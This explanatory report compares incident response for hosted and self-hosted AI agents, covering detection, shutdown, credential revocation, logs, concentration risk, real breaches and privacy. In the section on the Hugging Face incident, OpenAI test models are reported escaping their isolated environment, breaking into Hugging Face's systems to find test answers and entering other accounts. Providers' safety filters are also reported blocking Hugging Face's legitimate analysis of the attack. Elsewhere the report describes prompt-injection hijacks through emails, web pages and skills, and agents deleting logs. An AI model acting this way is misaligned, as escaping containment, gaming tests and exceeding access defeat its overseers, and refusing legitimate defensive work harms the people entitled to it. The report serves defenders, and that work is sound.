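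Official guidance on agents is new. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with security agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It came out on 1 May, according to CISA (2026), one of the US agencies. The agencies tell organisations to write and test procedures for a compromised agent, and they list many useful controls, but they don't set out such a procedure. NIST's *AI incident response*, a set of workshop slides, lists two planned projects. One would update incident response practices for attacks on AI systems, and the other would cover misuse and malfunction. The second might answer the complaint that NIST's existing examples all begin with an attacker, though it focuses on national security and public safety.

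The most practical instructions come from companies that make or secure agents. For example, Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) covers self-hosted agents, and Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) covers attacks through MCP tools.

### Noticing the problem

A hijacked agent is hard to notice because it acts under an identity that other systems trust. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker uses a purchasing agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the agent has permission to do both.

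*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes break-in tests that IBM researchers carried out in 2025 on two proprietary agent products, one for fixing software bugs and one for building chatbots. The developers relied on monitoring designed for older applications, which didn't flag the malicious activity because the commands came from a trusted internal service and not from an outside address. Both products ran on company servers, so professional hosting doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice an attack.

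A provider has the advantage of seeing many customers. If the same fake delivery notice reaches a hundred agents and they all start emailing contracts to one address, the provider may recognise the pattern and block it for everyone, whereas a hundred self-hosters would each see one odd message. This is among the best arguments for hosting, but the leaks in ChatGPT, Copilot and AgentCore aren't evidence for or against it, because they were flaws that outside researchers found, not known attacks on customers.

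Providers also can't always tell which actions a customer wanted. Anthropic warns customers who run their own sandboxes that it can detect unusual usage but can't know that someone has stolen their key. Customers can set a spending limit on a session. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, the session pauses when it reaches the limit, which restricts how long a hijacked agent can work unnoticed. Customers can also stream tool calls to their own monitoring systems. Clinton expected this to reveal anything unexpected in Anthropic's incident-response agent within minutes.

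Nobody watches a self-hosted agent unless its owner arranges it. OpenClaw's *Incident response* lists security reports, public discussions and automated code scans as the project maintainers' sources of warnings. None of these comes from inside users' machines. Microsoft gives companies ready-made searches that show which computers run OpenClaw and when it opens a network port or starts a download tool. The searches require Microsoft's security software and someone who can tell an attack from normal work, because OpenClaw also starts download tools for legitimate reasons. A private user is more likely to learn of an incident from other people, for example when a client asks about a strange email.

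### Stopping the agent

The owner of a self-hosted agent can stop it without asking anyone. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells her to quit the gateway, or the Mac app that supervises it, then close outside connections and restrict who can message the agent. She can also disconnect the laptop from the network. But she needs physical or remote access to the laptop, and quitting the gateway may not stop a separate program that a malicious skill has installed. If she is out and texts the agent to stop, she is relying on an agent that an attacker may control.

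A customer of Claude Managed Agents can stop a session remotely by sending an interrupt and waiting for the session to become idle. However, the interrupt doesn't end the agent's workflow runs, which can stay open while the session is idle. Anthropic advises customers to message the agent to ask it to stop its runs, or to wait until they finish. Such a request is poor protection against a hijacked agent because it depends on the model's cooperation, and Anthropic warns customers not to treat model behaviour as a security control. The customer also can't remove the agent's tools while a run is open. Archiving the session might end the run or return an error.

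Claude Cowork has a simpler control, a switch that disconnects every user's accounts and also affects sessions already running. Clinton advises companies to plan three levels of response in advance: disconnecting everyone, withdrawing access from one group, or blocking only the actions that change data in one service. These controls belong to the organisation that configures the agent. Someone who gives work to an Asana AI Teammate would depend on whatever means Asana provides to stop it.

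Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. The email with the contracts is on the stranger's mail server, where neither the user nor the provider can delete it. Colleagues may already have downloaded the altered code. The agent may also have set up a forwarding rule in the user's mailbox, and the mail company will keep applying that rule after the agent has stopped. For this reason, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval before actions that are hard to reverse.

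### What the model company can cut off

Most self-hosted agents rely on an outside model. IMDA, Singapore's media and digital regulator, notes this about OpenClaw. The model company could therefore also stop an agent by suspending the user's account or key, so that the agent can't get its next step from that model. Suspending a stolen key also stops an attacker from using the model at the user's expense. Because the company receives prompts from many self-hosters, it might spot an attack that none of them could see alone.

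However, the model company can't remove a malicious skill from the machine, correct a false memory or cancel a stolen mail token. Programs already running on the laptop can continue without the model, and anyone who controls the gateway may be able to switch it to another company's model.

No company has this power over an agent whose model runs locally. The user gains independence, but during an incident she may be the only person who can stop the agent.

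### Revoking credentials

The user has to cancel a stolen token through the service that issued it, such as an email provider. That service decides whether to accept the token each time someone presents it, so stopping the agent doesn't disable an attacker's copy. Many services also issue a refresh token, which its holder can exchange for new access tokens, so waiting for the stolen access token to expire may not help.

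OpenClaw advises self-hosters to assume compromise if secrets have leaked. They need to replace the gateway's password or token, the secrets on other devices that can call the gateway, and the credentials for messaging apps and model providers. Using another device to do this is safer because an attacker may be able to read whatever they type or save on the affected laptop. They should replace their email credentials first, since reset links for their other accounts go to that mailbox.

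The vault in Claude Managed Agents reduces the cleanup, because the attacker probably has no copy of the credentials in it. Anthropic rechecks stored credentials periodically, so replacing or deleting one takes effect in running sessions without a restart, though possibly after a delay. Archiving a whole vault erases its secrets and prevents new sessions from using it, but running sessions continue, so the customer has to interrupt them separately. Archiving a vault also keeps a record for auditors, unlike deleting it. OpenAI offers similar vaults for its hosted agents.

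Deleting a token from a vault removes only the provider's copy. If the attacker has another copy, perhaps because someone pasted the token into a prompt, the customer still has to revoke the token with the mail company.

An attacker may also have approved another app's access to the account. Microsoft lists such approvals, called OAuth consents, among the ways attackers keep control. Replacing the agent's own token doesn't revoke them, so the user has to check the list of connected apps in each account.

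Revoking an agent's access is easier when the agent has its own identity. If it uses an employee's login, the company may have to lock out the employee too, and the logs may not show which of them did what. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Okta, Cloudflare and several other organisations told NIST that agents need unique credentials and revocation at machine speed. Okta sells identity services and would benefit from this, but the argument applies whichever company's product is used.

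### Permissions that change during a task

A program may check an agent's permissions only when a task starts. If the user starts a six-hour task at nine and at noon withdraws the agent's permission to send email, the agent could keep sending email until three.

The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a customer-support agent that relies on old approvals. After an attacker compromises its scheduling add-on, the agent can still use sensitive account functions that should require a new check each time. The agencies recommend checking identity and permission for every request against a central system. According to ClawBeat's summary, OpenClaw's September audit led to a similar recommendation.

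In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic checks the key for a customer-run sandbox on every request, so revoking the key takes effect at the next call. But it rechecks vault credentials only periodically, and customers can't change a session's tools until the session is idle. Checking every request adds some delay, though few people would notice it in a task that lasts for hours.

### Finding out what the agent did

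The user needs to know which emails the agent read, what it sent and which message hijacked it. An intruder has good reason to destroy that information.

In Claude Managed Agents, malicious code in the sandbox can't rewrite the session log because Anthropic keeps the log outside the sandbox. Transcripts remain until the customer deletes them, but a customer in a hurry could easily destroy evidence by deleting a session, which permanently removes its events, its sandbox and the files it produced. Archiving the session instead preserves its history. An attacker with a stolen API key might also be able to delete sessions, so exporting a copy is worthwhile.

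Customers still depend on the provider for the rest of the evidence, because only the provider can investigate whether another tenant broke through the isolation or one of the provider's employees opened the data. A session log shows what the agent did, but it wouldn't necessarily show either of these.

Even the evidence that customers can see takes preparation. In June, Microsoft (2026) published a playbook for reconstructing what Copilot and agents on its Azure AI services have done. Investigators use it to establish which agents exist, how they are set up, what data they had permission to read and whether they used that permission as expected. The playbook covers both the necessary settings and the searches. Turning on recording after an attack won't recover activity that wasn't recorded at the time.

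On a self-hosted machine, the intruder can reach the evidence of the attack. By default, OpenClaw writes its log to a temporary folder and saves transcripts elsewhere on the same machine. A hijacked agent without a sandbox may be able to alter or delete both. Many systems also empty the temporary folder on restart, so rebooting may erase the log.

In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical cases, an insider asks an agent that updates software to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a human review any request to delete them.

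Self-hosters can protect their logs by copying them to another machine as they are written. UiPath's *Safer defaults for enterprise OpenClaw deployments* describes a virtual machine that users can start with one command. The gateway runs on it under a separate user account, and another program continuously copies the logs to Microsoft's Azure cloud. An intruder might stop the copying but would find it harder to change the logs already copied.

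A self-hoster also controls all the evidence on her machine. She can copy the entire disk, give the copy to a specialist and keep it for as long as she likes. Eykholt and colleagues point out that open-source agents often run on a single machine, while a company's agent may run across several machines and services. A self-hoster may therefore find it easier to reconstruct what happened, if nobody has tampered with her logs.

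The most useful record may be missing whether the agent is hosted or self-hosted. Eykholt and colleagues found that logs didn't always include an agent's internal activity (its reasoning, the action it chose and the result it received). An ordinary system log might show that a program sent the contracts but not which email prompted it. The mail company's records can provide some of the missing information, and an intruder on the agent's machine can't edit them.

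### Restoring a clean state

Restarting a hijacked OpenClaw agent doesn't clean it, because its memory, skills and settings remain on the disk. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web pages, the user's commands and the output of skills in the same way, without trust levels or an expiry date, so the owner can't simply delete everything that came from outside. In a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer, a malicious web page planted instructions in the agent's later prompts, and the researchers could then send the agent new commands from a remote server. In February, MITRE was still investigating how to stop attackers from changing an agent's settings to turn off its security features.

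Microsoft recommends treating the machine as disposable, reinstalling regularly and rebuilding immediately if the agent behaves oddly. A backup of OpenClaw's workspace folder preserves the agent's working state without its credentials. A backup of the whole OpenClaw folder is easier to restore, but it brings back tokens that an attacker may have copied. Either backup may contain false memories if the owner made it after the attack.

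On some machines, even reinstalling OpenClaw isn't enough. Eykholt and colleagues warn that if the agent can use administrator powers without a password, an attacker could change the user's passwords and keep control of the machine. The owner then has to erase the machine. This is a small job on a spare Mac mini but tedious on an everyday laptop, so many people will probably delete only the suspicious skill.

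A customer using a hosted agent can get a new sandbox by starting a new session. But deleting the old session in Claude Managed Agents doesn't affect memory stores, skills, agent settings or uploaded files, so a false memory or malicious skill can carry over into the next session. The customer has to check all four, although memory stores are easier to check because they have saved versions.

Some supposedly disposable environments also retain data. On the chatbot-building platform, Eykholt and colleagues found that files persisted from one container to another, so one user might have been able to read another's files. Customers would have had to rely on the provider to notice and fix this.

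### Telling the people affected

The people affected include everyone whose emails the attacker read, anyone who received a message in the user's name, and colleagues who use the altered code. Whether the agent is hosted or self-hosted, the user usually has to warn them herself, because she knows who they are and what they sent her.

If someone breaks into the provider's own systems, a customer may not know until the provider tells her. Microsoft finished repairing Copilot's ReLeak flaws before the public heard about them, which protected customers. After a real theft, a similar delay would prevent customers from warning anyone, though the law requires notice in some cases. Anthropic can automatically notify customers when a credential fails to refresh or someone archives or deletes it, but these notifications don't cover break-ins to Anthropic's own systems.

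A self-hoster can act without waiting for a provider, but she also has to notice the incident without a provider's alert. OpenClaw tells users what to collect for a report, including the time, the software version, the relevant transcripts, what the attacker sent and whether the gateway was exposed. Reporting the incident to the maintainers may lead to a fix that protects other users. MITRE also runs a database where people can share AI incidents. Even if she reports the incident to both, she still needs to tell the client who received a fake invoice.

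### How long does a response take?

Clinton cites a 2026 Ponemon Institute report in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. He argues that agents work so fast that companies need to respond in minutes. But the 67-day average covers insider incidents in general, so it is a poor estimate of how long it takes to contain a hijacked agent.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance and the instructions from OpenClaw, Anthropic and Microsoft's OpenClaw team give no measured detection or response times for agents. Hosted tools should make some steps faster, such as replacing a sandbox, but these documents don't show how much time the tools save in a real incident.

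### A stolen token, hour by hour

The times in this illustrative timeline are invented. In both versions, the user has saved her mailbox token in a text file that the agent can read. In the hosted version, she uploaded the file instead of putting the token in the vault. She has a recent backup and responds quickly.

| Time | Agent on her laptop | Hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The agent follows a malicious email and sends the token to an attacker | The agent does the same |
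| 09:10 | The attacker starts using her mailbox from another computer | The attacker does the same |
| 11:30 | A client calls about a strange invoice from her address | The client makes the same call |
| 11:40 | She disconnects the laptop from the network | She interrupts the session and it becomes idle |
| 12:00 | From her phone, she cancels the token with her mail company and checks for forwarding rules | She does the same |
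| 12:30 | She quits the gateway and copies the logs and transcripts before restarting | She exports the session log and archives the session |
| 14:00 | She replaces every other credential on the laptop | She replaces any others in files or prompts; those in the vault were out of reach |
| 16:00 | She warns her clients and colleagues | She does the same |
| Tuesday | She erases the laptop, reinstalls her software and restores a backup from before the attack | She deletes the file, checks the memory store and skills, and starts a new session |

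In both versions, the attacker has access to her mailbox for two hours and 50 minutes, including 20 minutes after the agent has stopped. Hosting spares her most of Tuesday's work, but it would have shortened the attacker's access only if the provider had noticed the attack before the client called. If she had kept the token only in the vault, the attacker could have used her mailbox only through the agent, and would have lost access when the agent stopped at 11:40.

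## What happens when one provider holds everyone's agents?

The attacker in the last example got into one user's mailbox, but an attacker who breaks into a provider may get into the mailboxes of all its customers, because the provider runs the same software for everyone and stores the credentials for their accounts. One flaw, stolen key or outage can affect every customer on the same day. Someone who breaks into a self-hoster's laptop usually gets only that person's accounts.

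Concentration also makes an attack worth more effort. Suppose a break-in costs a million dollars in skilled work. Hardly anyone would spend that to read one private user's email, but for a store of 100,000 people's credentials, the cost is ten dollars per person. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, called the cloud "a high-value target" for many kinds of attacker, including foreign states.

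### The monoculture argument

Long before AI agents existed, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned about the dominance of Microsoft Windows. It called this dominance a monoculture, after farms that grow a single variety of a crop and can lose all of it to one disease. A worm, a program that copies itself between computers, could infect nearly every Windows machine if it could infect one, and each infected machine would then attack others. Geer and colleagues called this cascade failure. Spare computers don't protect against it if they have the same weakness, so they proposed that governments require variety by letting no operating system run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

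Even half of all agents may be too many for one provider to hold. In ACM Queue's *The Evolution of Security* (2007), Geer cited a simulation in which the risk of a general collapse jumped once about 40% of computers were alike. The technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) explained that common products suffer more from worms and viruses because attackers prefer them as targets and because an infection spreads faster when most of the machines it tries are vulnerable.

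Critics replied that variety is expensive and hard to achieve. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets to make maintenance cheaper, rather than buying as many types of aircraft as possible in case one has a design defect. Microsoft's Scott Charney, quoted in CRN's *Security Guru*, said that more use of Linux would only create a "duoculture", and that true diversity would take thousands of operating systems.

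In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) criticised an argument he had helped Geer and others write. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, which is partly why the Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought one system locked down by experts was much safer than two run by less skilled people.

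Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, summarised a workshop on the same question for the US Air Force. (This is Fred Schneider of Cornell University, not Schneier.) The experts there expected that using a single, carefully set up configuration would prevent configuration mistakes. They believed these mistakes were the most common way for attackers to get in, but had no data to confirm it. They also expected uniformity to make software flaws more dangerous, since every machine would have them.

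Many of the OpenClaw control pages that strangers could reach in early 2026 were exposed by careless settings. A provider can prevent that mistake for all its customers, but a flaw in the provider's harness is in every customer's agent.

Geer distinguished cascade failure from an attack on something unique and essential, such as the GPS satellites. He thought defending a unique target was mainly a matter of whether its owner was willing to pay. A provider's credential store is a unique target on a smaller scale, while thousands of OpenClaw copies with the same unpatched flaw are closer to the Windows machines of 2003. Geer and colleagues also saw the danger growing fastest among ordinary users, who "should not need to be" security experts. Their paper gives good reasons not to put everyone with one provider, and nearly as good reasons not to ask everyone to run OpenClaw.

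### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose 100,000 people host their own agents, and each has a 2% chance per year of a break-in, independently of everyone else. On average, this gives 2,000 victims a year. The standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 44, so in 19 years out of 20 the number of victims falls between roughly 1,900 and 2,100.

Suppose they all move to one provider, and there is a 0.5% chance per year that an attacker takes over the entire service. The average falls to 500 victims a year, but there are no victims in about 199 years out of 200 and 100,000 in the other one. Geer wrote that when things are all alike, their protection "has to be flawless or they all die together", while things that differ can rely on the law of large numbers.

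Each customer's risk is now a quarter of what it was, so a user who considers only herself should move to the provider. A government or an insurer might disagree, because after a break-in there, 100,000 people would need help from the same banks, mail companies and security specialists in the same week. If this made the break-in more than four times as harmful to each victim, the provider would be the worse choice even on average.

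The example understates the provider's risk, because the 0.5% covers only a takeover of the whole service. Individual hosted agents can also follow instructions in malicious emails. If such emails account for half of the self-hosters' 2%, and are equally dangerous to hosted customers, the provider's average rises from 500 victims a year to about 1,500.

Customers would also find it very hard to check whether the provider's yearly risk is really 0.5%. With 100,000 independent self-hosters, one year of data would be enough to estimate their 2% risk quite precisely. For a single provider, the chance of going ten years without a total compromise is 95% if the yearly risk is 0.5%, 82% if it is 2%, and 60% if it is 5%. Customers could therefore learn little about their provider's risk from ten years without a total compromise, and Perplexity Computer has been on sale only since February 2026.

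### Self-hosters are not independent

In practice, self-hosters share risks too. Most OpenClaw users run much the same code, so they shared the one-click flaw of January 2026. They also get their skills from the same registry, so one malicious skill can reach many of them. Most rely on one of a few model companies, and many rent servers from the same few cloud companies.

Suppose, in the same example, that each self-hoster has a separate risk of 1.6% a year, and that there is also a 1% chance each year that attackers exploit a shared flaw on 40% of all copies. The average is still 2,000 victims a year, but in a year when attackers exploit the shared flaw, there are more than 40,000.

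| Arrangement | Average victims per year | Usual year | Bad year | How often the bad year comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosters with separate risks | 2,000 | About 2,000 | About 2,100 | Every few decades |
| Self-hosters with a shared flaw | 2,000 | About 1,600 | Over 40,000 | Once in 100 years |
| One provider | 500 | 0 | 100,000 | Once in 200 years |
| Ten separate providers | 500 | 0 | 10,000 | Once in about 20 years |

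The 40% is a guess. Schneier's point about the Storm worm suggests it is too high, because self-hosters have different settings, networks and versions. A provider's customers have less of this accidental protection, since they usually all run the same version.

Splitting customers among ten providers with 10,000 each, as in the last row of the table, partly answers Charney's objection. It doesn't lower the average, but it makes the worst likely year a tenth as bad, and it doesn't require thousands of operating systems. Schneier's argument that a mixed network is only as secure as its weakest part applies to machines that trust each other, whereas a break-in at one provider doesn't normally open the accounts at another.

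The ten providers must also be as secure as the single large one and fail independently, which may be too much to expect. If each had a 2% risk instead of 0.5%, the average would return to 2,000 victims a year. Several companies sell hosted copies of OpenClaw, so one flaw in its code could affect all their customers. Providers that look unrelated may also rent servers from the same cloud or use the same model.

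### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, a group linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations, including email from the accounts of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. A provider uses a signing key to issue tokens that prove who a user is, so anyone who holds the key can pose as any user it covers. This key should have worked only for consumer mailboxes, but a flaw in Microsoft's login system made it work for companies and governments too. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the group could use it to open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

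A customer, the US State Department, was the first to notice the intrusion. On 15 June, its security team detected unusual access to the department's mail, and the next day an alarm the team had built produced several alerts. The alarm depended on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. By then the group had downloaded about 60,000 of the department's emails. It had access to some victims' mailboxes for at least six weeks.

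After the State Department contacted Microsoft, the company took ten days to realise that someone was forging tokens. Unlike any customer, Microsoft could then identify the 21 other organisations and 503 affected users and block the forged tokens on its own servers, which protected everyone at once.

The board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed doing so. In early 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group got the key.

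Storm-0558 could have opened almost any mailbox, but it targeted about 500 people, presumably because it was spying and wanted to stay hidden. The worked example assumes that everyone becomes a victim in the bad year, so it may overstate the damage a spy would do. Criminals who want money or passwords have less reason to limit the number of victims.

### The stolen Drift tokens

The theft of tokens from Drift is a closer match for today's agents. Drift is Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams. Companies connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which holds their customer records, so Drift stored tokens for hundreds of companies. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from these Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. The attackers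 then searched the data for passwords and keys to other services. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

Those organisations had not made a mistake in their own settings, and the investigators found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The attackers also didn't have to hijack a chat agent. A vault like Anthropic's wouldn't help against an attacker who breaks into the vault itself. If each company had kept its token on its own machine, the attackers would have needed hundreds of separate break-ins.

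Containment was quick once it began. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every active Drift token, including refresh tokens. No group of 700 self-hosters could have done that in a day. But the thefts had started twelve days earlier, and cancelling the tokens did not secure passwords that the attackers had already found in the stolen records. Each customer had to search for and replace those passwords.

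Salesloft's first statement also understated the extent of the theft, indicating that only companies with the Salesforce connection were affected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues added that the attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and they advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen. A company that relied on the first statement could have responded eight days late.

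### Outages

An outage can stop all of a provider's agents at once, though it doesn't expose anyone's data. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had failures within a few hours of each other. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. Tiwari (2026) counted more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT from US users in *Global AI Blackout*.

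Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that the companies gave different causes. OpenAI had a routing error that lasted about half an hour, followed by a second period of errors. Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, and some of its services were down for about three and a half hours. It apologised to "impacted compute partners", other companies that use the centre, without naming them. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* raised the possibility that the services share a hidden dependency, but nobody has confirmed one.

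Self-hosting an agent gave little protection that morning, because Claude's API, which self-hosted agents and other companies' software use to reach the model, failed along with its website. A self-hoster who switched her OpenClaw agent from Claude to Grok might have found Grok's API down too. Only people who ran a model on their own hardware, or used a provider whose service was still up, could carry on.

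Most outages are short. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, which relies largely on users' complaints, lists 22 incidents in the year to 3 September, totalling about 22 and a half hours, or roughly 0.25% of the year. On 23 November, errors affected Claude's website, its API, Claude Code and Cowork for 78 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), although Anthropic had deployed a fix within 18 minutes.

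An ordinary laptop is probably off or broken for longer than that in a year, though laptops don't all fail in the same hour. An outage that delays a reply to an email rarely matters, but one during an attack could be serious if it also prevents customers from interrupting their agents or reading the logs.

### When the harm leaves the provider

An incident in July 2026 began on one company's infrastructure and ended on that of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face found an AI agent system inside its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets, and it did not yet know who was responsible.

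Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a group of its own models. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals and was testing their hacking abilities in what it called a highly isolated environment. The models left that environment to look for the answers to the test and found them in Hugging Face's database. They also got into four accounts on four other services.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and stopped it before OpenAI got in touch. It repaired the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and told the police. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity but, according to its later technical report, OpenAI connected this with Hugging Face only on 20 July and told the company that day. Hugging Face therefore did most of the urgent work without knowing where the attack came from.

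The incident is direct evidence against Srinivas's argument that trouble stays inside a provider's sandbox, but weaker evidence about ordinary hosted agents. OpenAI says that the test settings differed from those of its public products, which have extra safeguards, and that the incident did not affect its customers' data. Few customers also ask their agents to carry out attacks. Still, the models escaped from an environment that a leading AI company with professional security staff had designed to contain such models.

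Hugging Face also couldn't rely on hosted models during the emergency. Its staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the records from going to another company. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to a programme for trusted security teams, but a small company under attack may not know it needs such access until it is too late to apply.

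### Do large providers defend themselves better?

Supporters of hosting can accept all of this and still argue that a large provider is much better defended than its customers would be alone. If 100,000 customers each contribute a dollar a month to security, the provider has $1.2 million a year to spend on specialists, while a self-hoster with a dollar a month can't hire anyone. Hugging Face also showed that a professional team can respond quickly to an attacker that works day and night.

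However, a company's size is a poor guide to how well it uses that money. Microsoft had over a billion customers in 2023, but it lacked controls that its competitors had, and it learned of the theft from one of its customers. Customers can judge a provider better by asking how it stores its keys, how often it replaces them and which logs it includes at no extra charge.

Isolation between tenants has a better record. None of the researchers who tested Google's and Amazon's agent platforms reported reaching another customer's data. But the tenants all share the software that keeps them apart, and Schneider warned that an attacker who compromises it can take control of every server that depends on it. Isolation also works only while the credentials are separate. Drift's customers had separate accounts at Salesforce, but the attackers had tokens for hundreds of those accounts.

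A provider can limit the damage in a bad year by dividing its customers into groups, each with its own keys, credential stores and administrators. Ten such groups would bring the worked example close to the row with ten providers, and customers would keep the same security team. The groups have to be separate in practice, though. Microsoft had separate keys for consumers and organisations, but a flaw in its login system made the separation useless.

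The strongest part of the reply is that a provider can stop an attack for everyone at once, as both Microsoft and Salesloft did. But a provider that cancels every token also stops every customer's agent. During the Drift incident, Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace and Google switched off Drift's connection to Workspace. A provider with 100,000 customers might hesitate to cancel every token over a suspicion, especially if only a few customers seem to be affected, and the attacker can keep using the remaining tokens while the provider decides.

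## What does a user give up by moving to a provider?

A provider's customers give up some privacy and control even if the provider is never breached and its service never fails. The provider can read their data because it runs the agent, and the agent needs an email in readable form to answer it. Courts and governments can order the provider to keep that data or hand it over. The provider also sets the terms and can raise the price or withdraw the service. Self-hosters avoid less of this than they may expect, because most send their prompts to a model company with many of the same powers.

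### What stays on the user's machine

With a self-hosted agent, the memory files, transcripts, logs and any documents the agent doesn't open stay on the user's disk. But the agent sends the emails it works on and any relevant memories to the model company in its prompts. Over several months, the company may receive most of what the memory files contain, a few lines at a time.

| Data | Hosted agent | Self-hosted, outside model | Self-hosted, local model |
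|---|---|---|---|
| Files the agent never opens | Her computer, plus the provider if she uploaded them | Her computer | Her computer |
| Emails and files it reads | Provider and model company | Her computer and the model company | Her computer |
| Memory | Provider; relevant parts go to the model company | Her disk; relevant parts go to the model company | Her disk |
| Logs and transcripts | Provider; model company may also keep prompts | Her disk; model company may also keep prompts | Her disk |
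| The mailbox | Mail company | Mail company | Mail company |

A user who runs a local model doesn't have to send her conversations to a model company. Perot and Chen (2026) describe in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* how to run OpenClaw and two other agents with three local models and a self-hosted chat server, so that no messaging company carries the conversations either. The agent's web searches would still go to a search engine, and its emails to their recipients. Unless the user can afford the hardware for the largest models, she also has to accept a weaker one, which may be easier to hijack.

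Providers promise different limits on how they use what they can read. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind KimiClaw, may train its models on consumers' conversations after removing identifying details. Even with the names removed, an email may still identify the people in it. According to Moonshot AI's *Data Usage and Sharing*, customers who object have to write to customer support, which registers the refusal within 30 days of verifying their identity.

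Other people whose personal information reaches a provider through a user's agent have usually not agreed to this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) tell users to get informed consent before uploading anyone's personal information, or to anonymise it first. A user whose agent reads her inbox can hardly do either, because she doesn't know what the next email will contain.

### Privacy risks that self-hosting adds

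*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, an analysis from May 2026, concludes that privacy depends less on local hosting than on how the user manages access, storage and add-ons. Its main concern about storage is that personal details accumulate. A user might ask OpenClaw to schedule a doctor's visit, remember what she likes to eat and draft messages in her usual tone. Each request reveals little, but the memory files, stored as plain text on her disk, can gradually become a detailed record of her health, habits and friendships.

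A second risk arises when several people share an agent. In the paper's example, a student tells a laboratory's agent that he will be away on Friday afternoon for a medical appointment. Another student then asks the agent who is free on Friday. If the agent uses the same context for both students, it may reveal the appointment, even though nobody attacked it. OpenClaw lets direct messages share one main session unless the operator sets up stronger isolation.

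The paper also describes how a request to answer one email can give the agent access to the whole mailbox, the contacts, the calendar and local files. A hosted agent with the same connections has the same problem and can also accumulate memories. The added risk of self-hosting is that the user has to secure the disk, vet the plugins, separate the people who share the agent and decide when to delete data. She has more control than a provider's customer but may not know what the agent has read, because OpenClaw's settings do more to restrict access than to show an ordinary user what happened.

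The remedies are mostly simple. The user can encrypt the whole disk, keep passwords out of the memory files, save short summaries instead of raw details, and delete transcripts she no longer needs. The paper draws on OpenClaw's documentation and earlier research, but it doesn't measure how often private information leaks in these ways.

### A court order to keep deleted chats

In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the records as possible evidence. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, but the order required it to keep deleted chats indefinitely.

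OpenAI asked the court to reconsider. The court refused because it thought it was too early to judge whether the demand was proportionate, according to *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, by the American law firm Duane Morris.

Whether the order covered a customer's data depended more on the customer's contract with OpenAI than on where the agent ran. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT among the affected products, along with the API, which self-hosted agents use to reach OpenAI's models. The order therefore covered a self-hoster whose OpenClaw agent used that API, even if she kept her own logs on an encrypted disk. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu were exempt, although OpenAI hosts both, and so were API customers with a zero-data-retention agreement,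 under which OpenAI doesn't store prompts or answers. A self-hoster without such an agreement could still keep her prompts out of OpenAI's records by using a local model or another company's model.

The two sides later agreed to end the duty to keep new records as of 26 September 2025, and the court approved this on 9 October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI also had to keep saving output for accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers had named.

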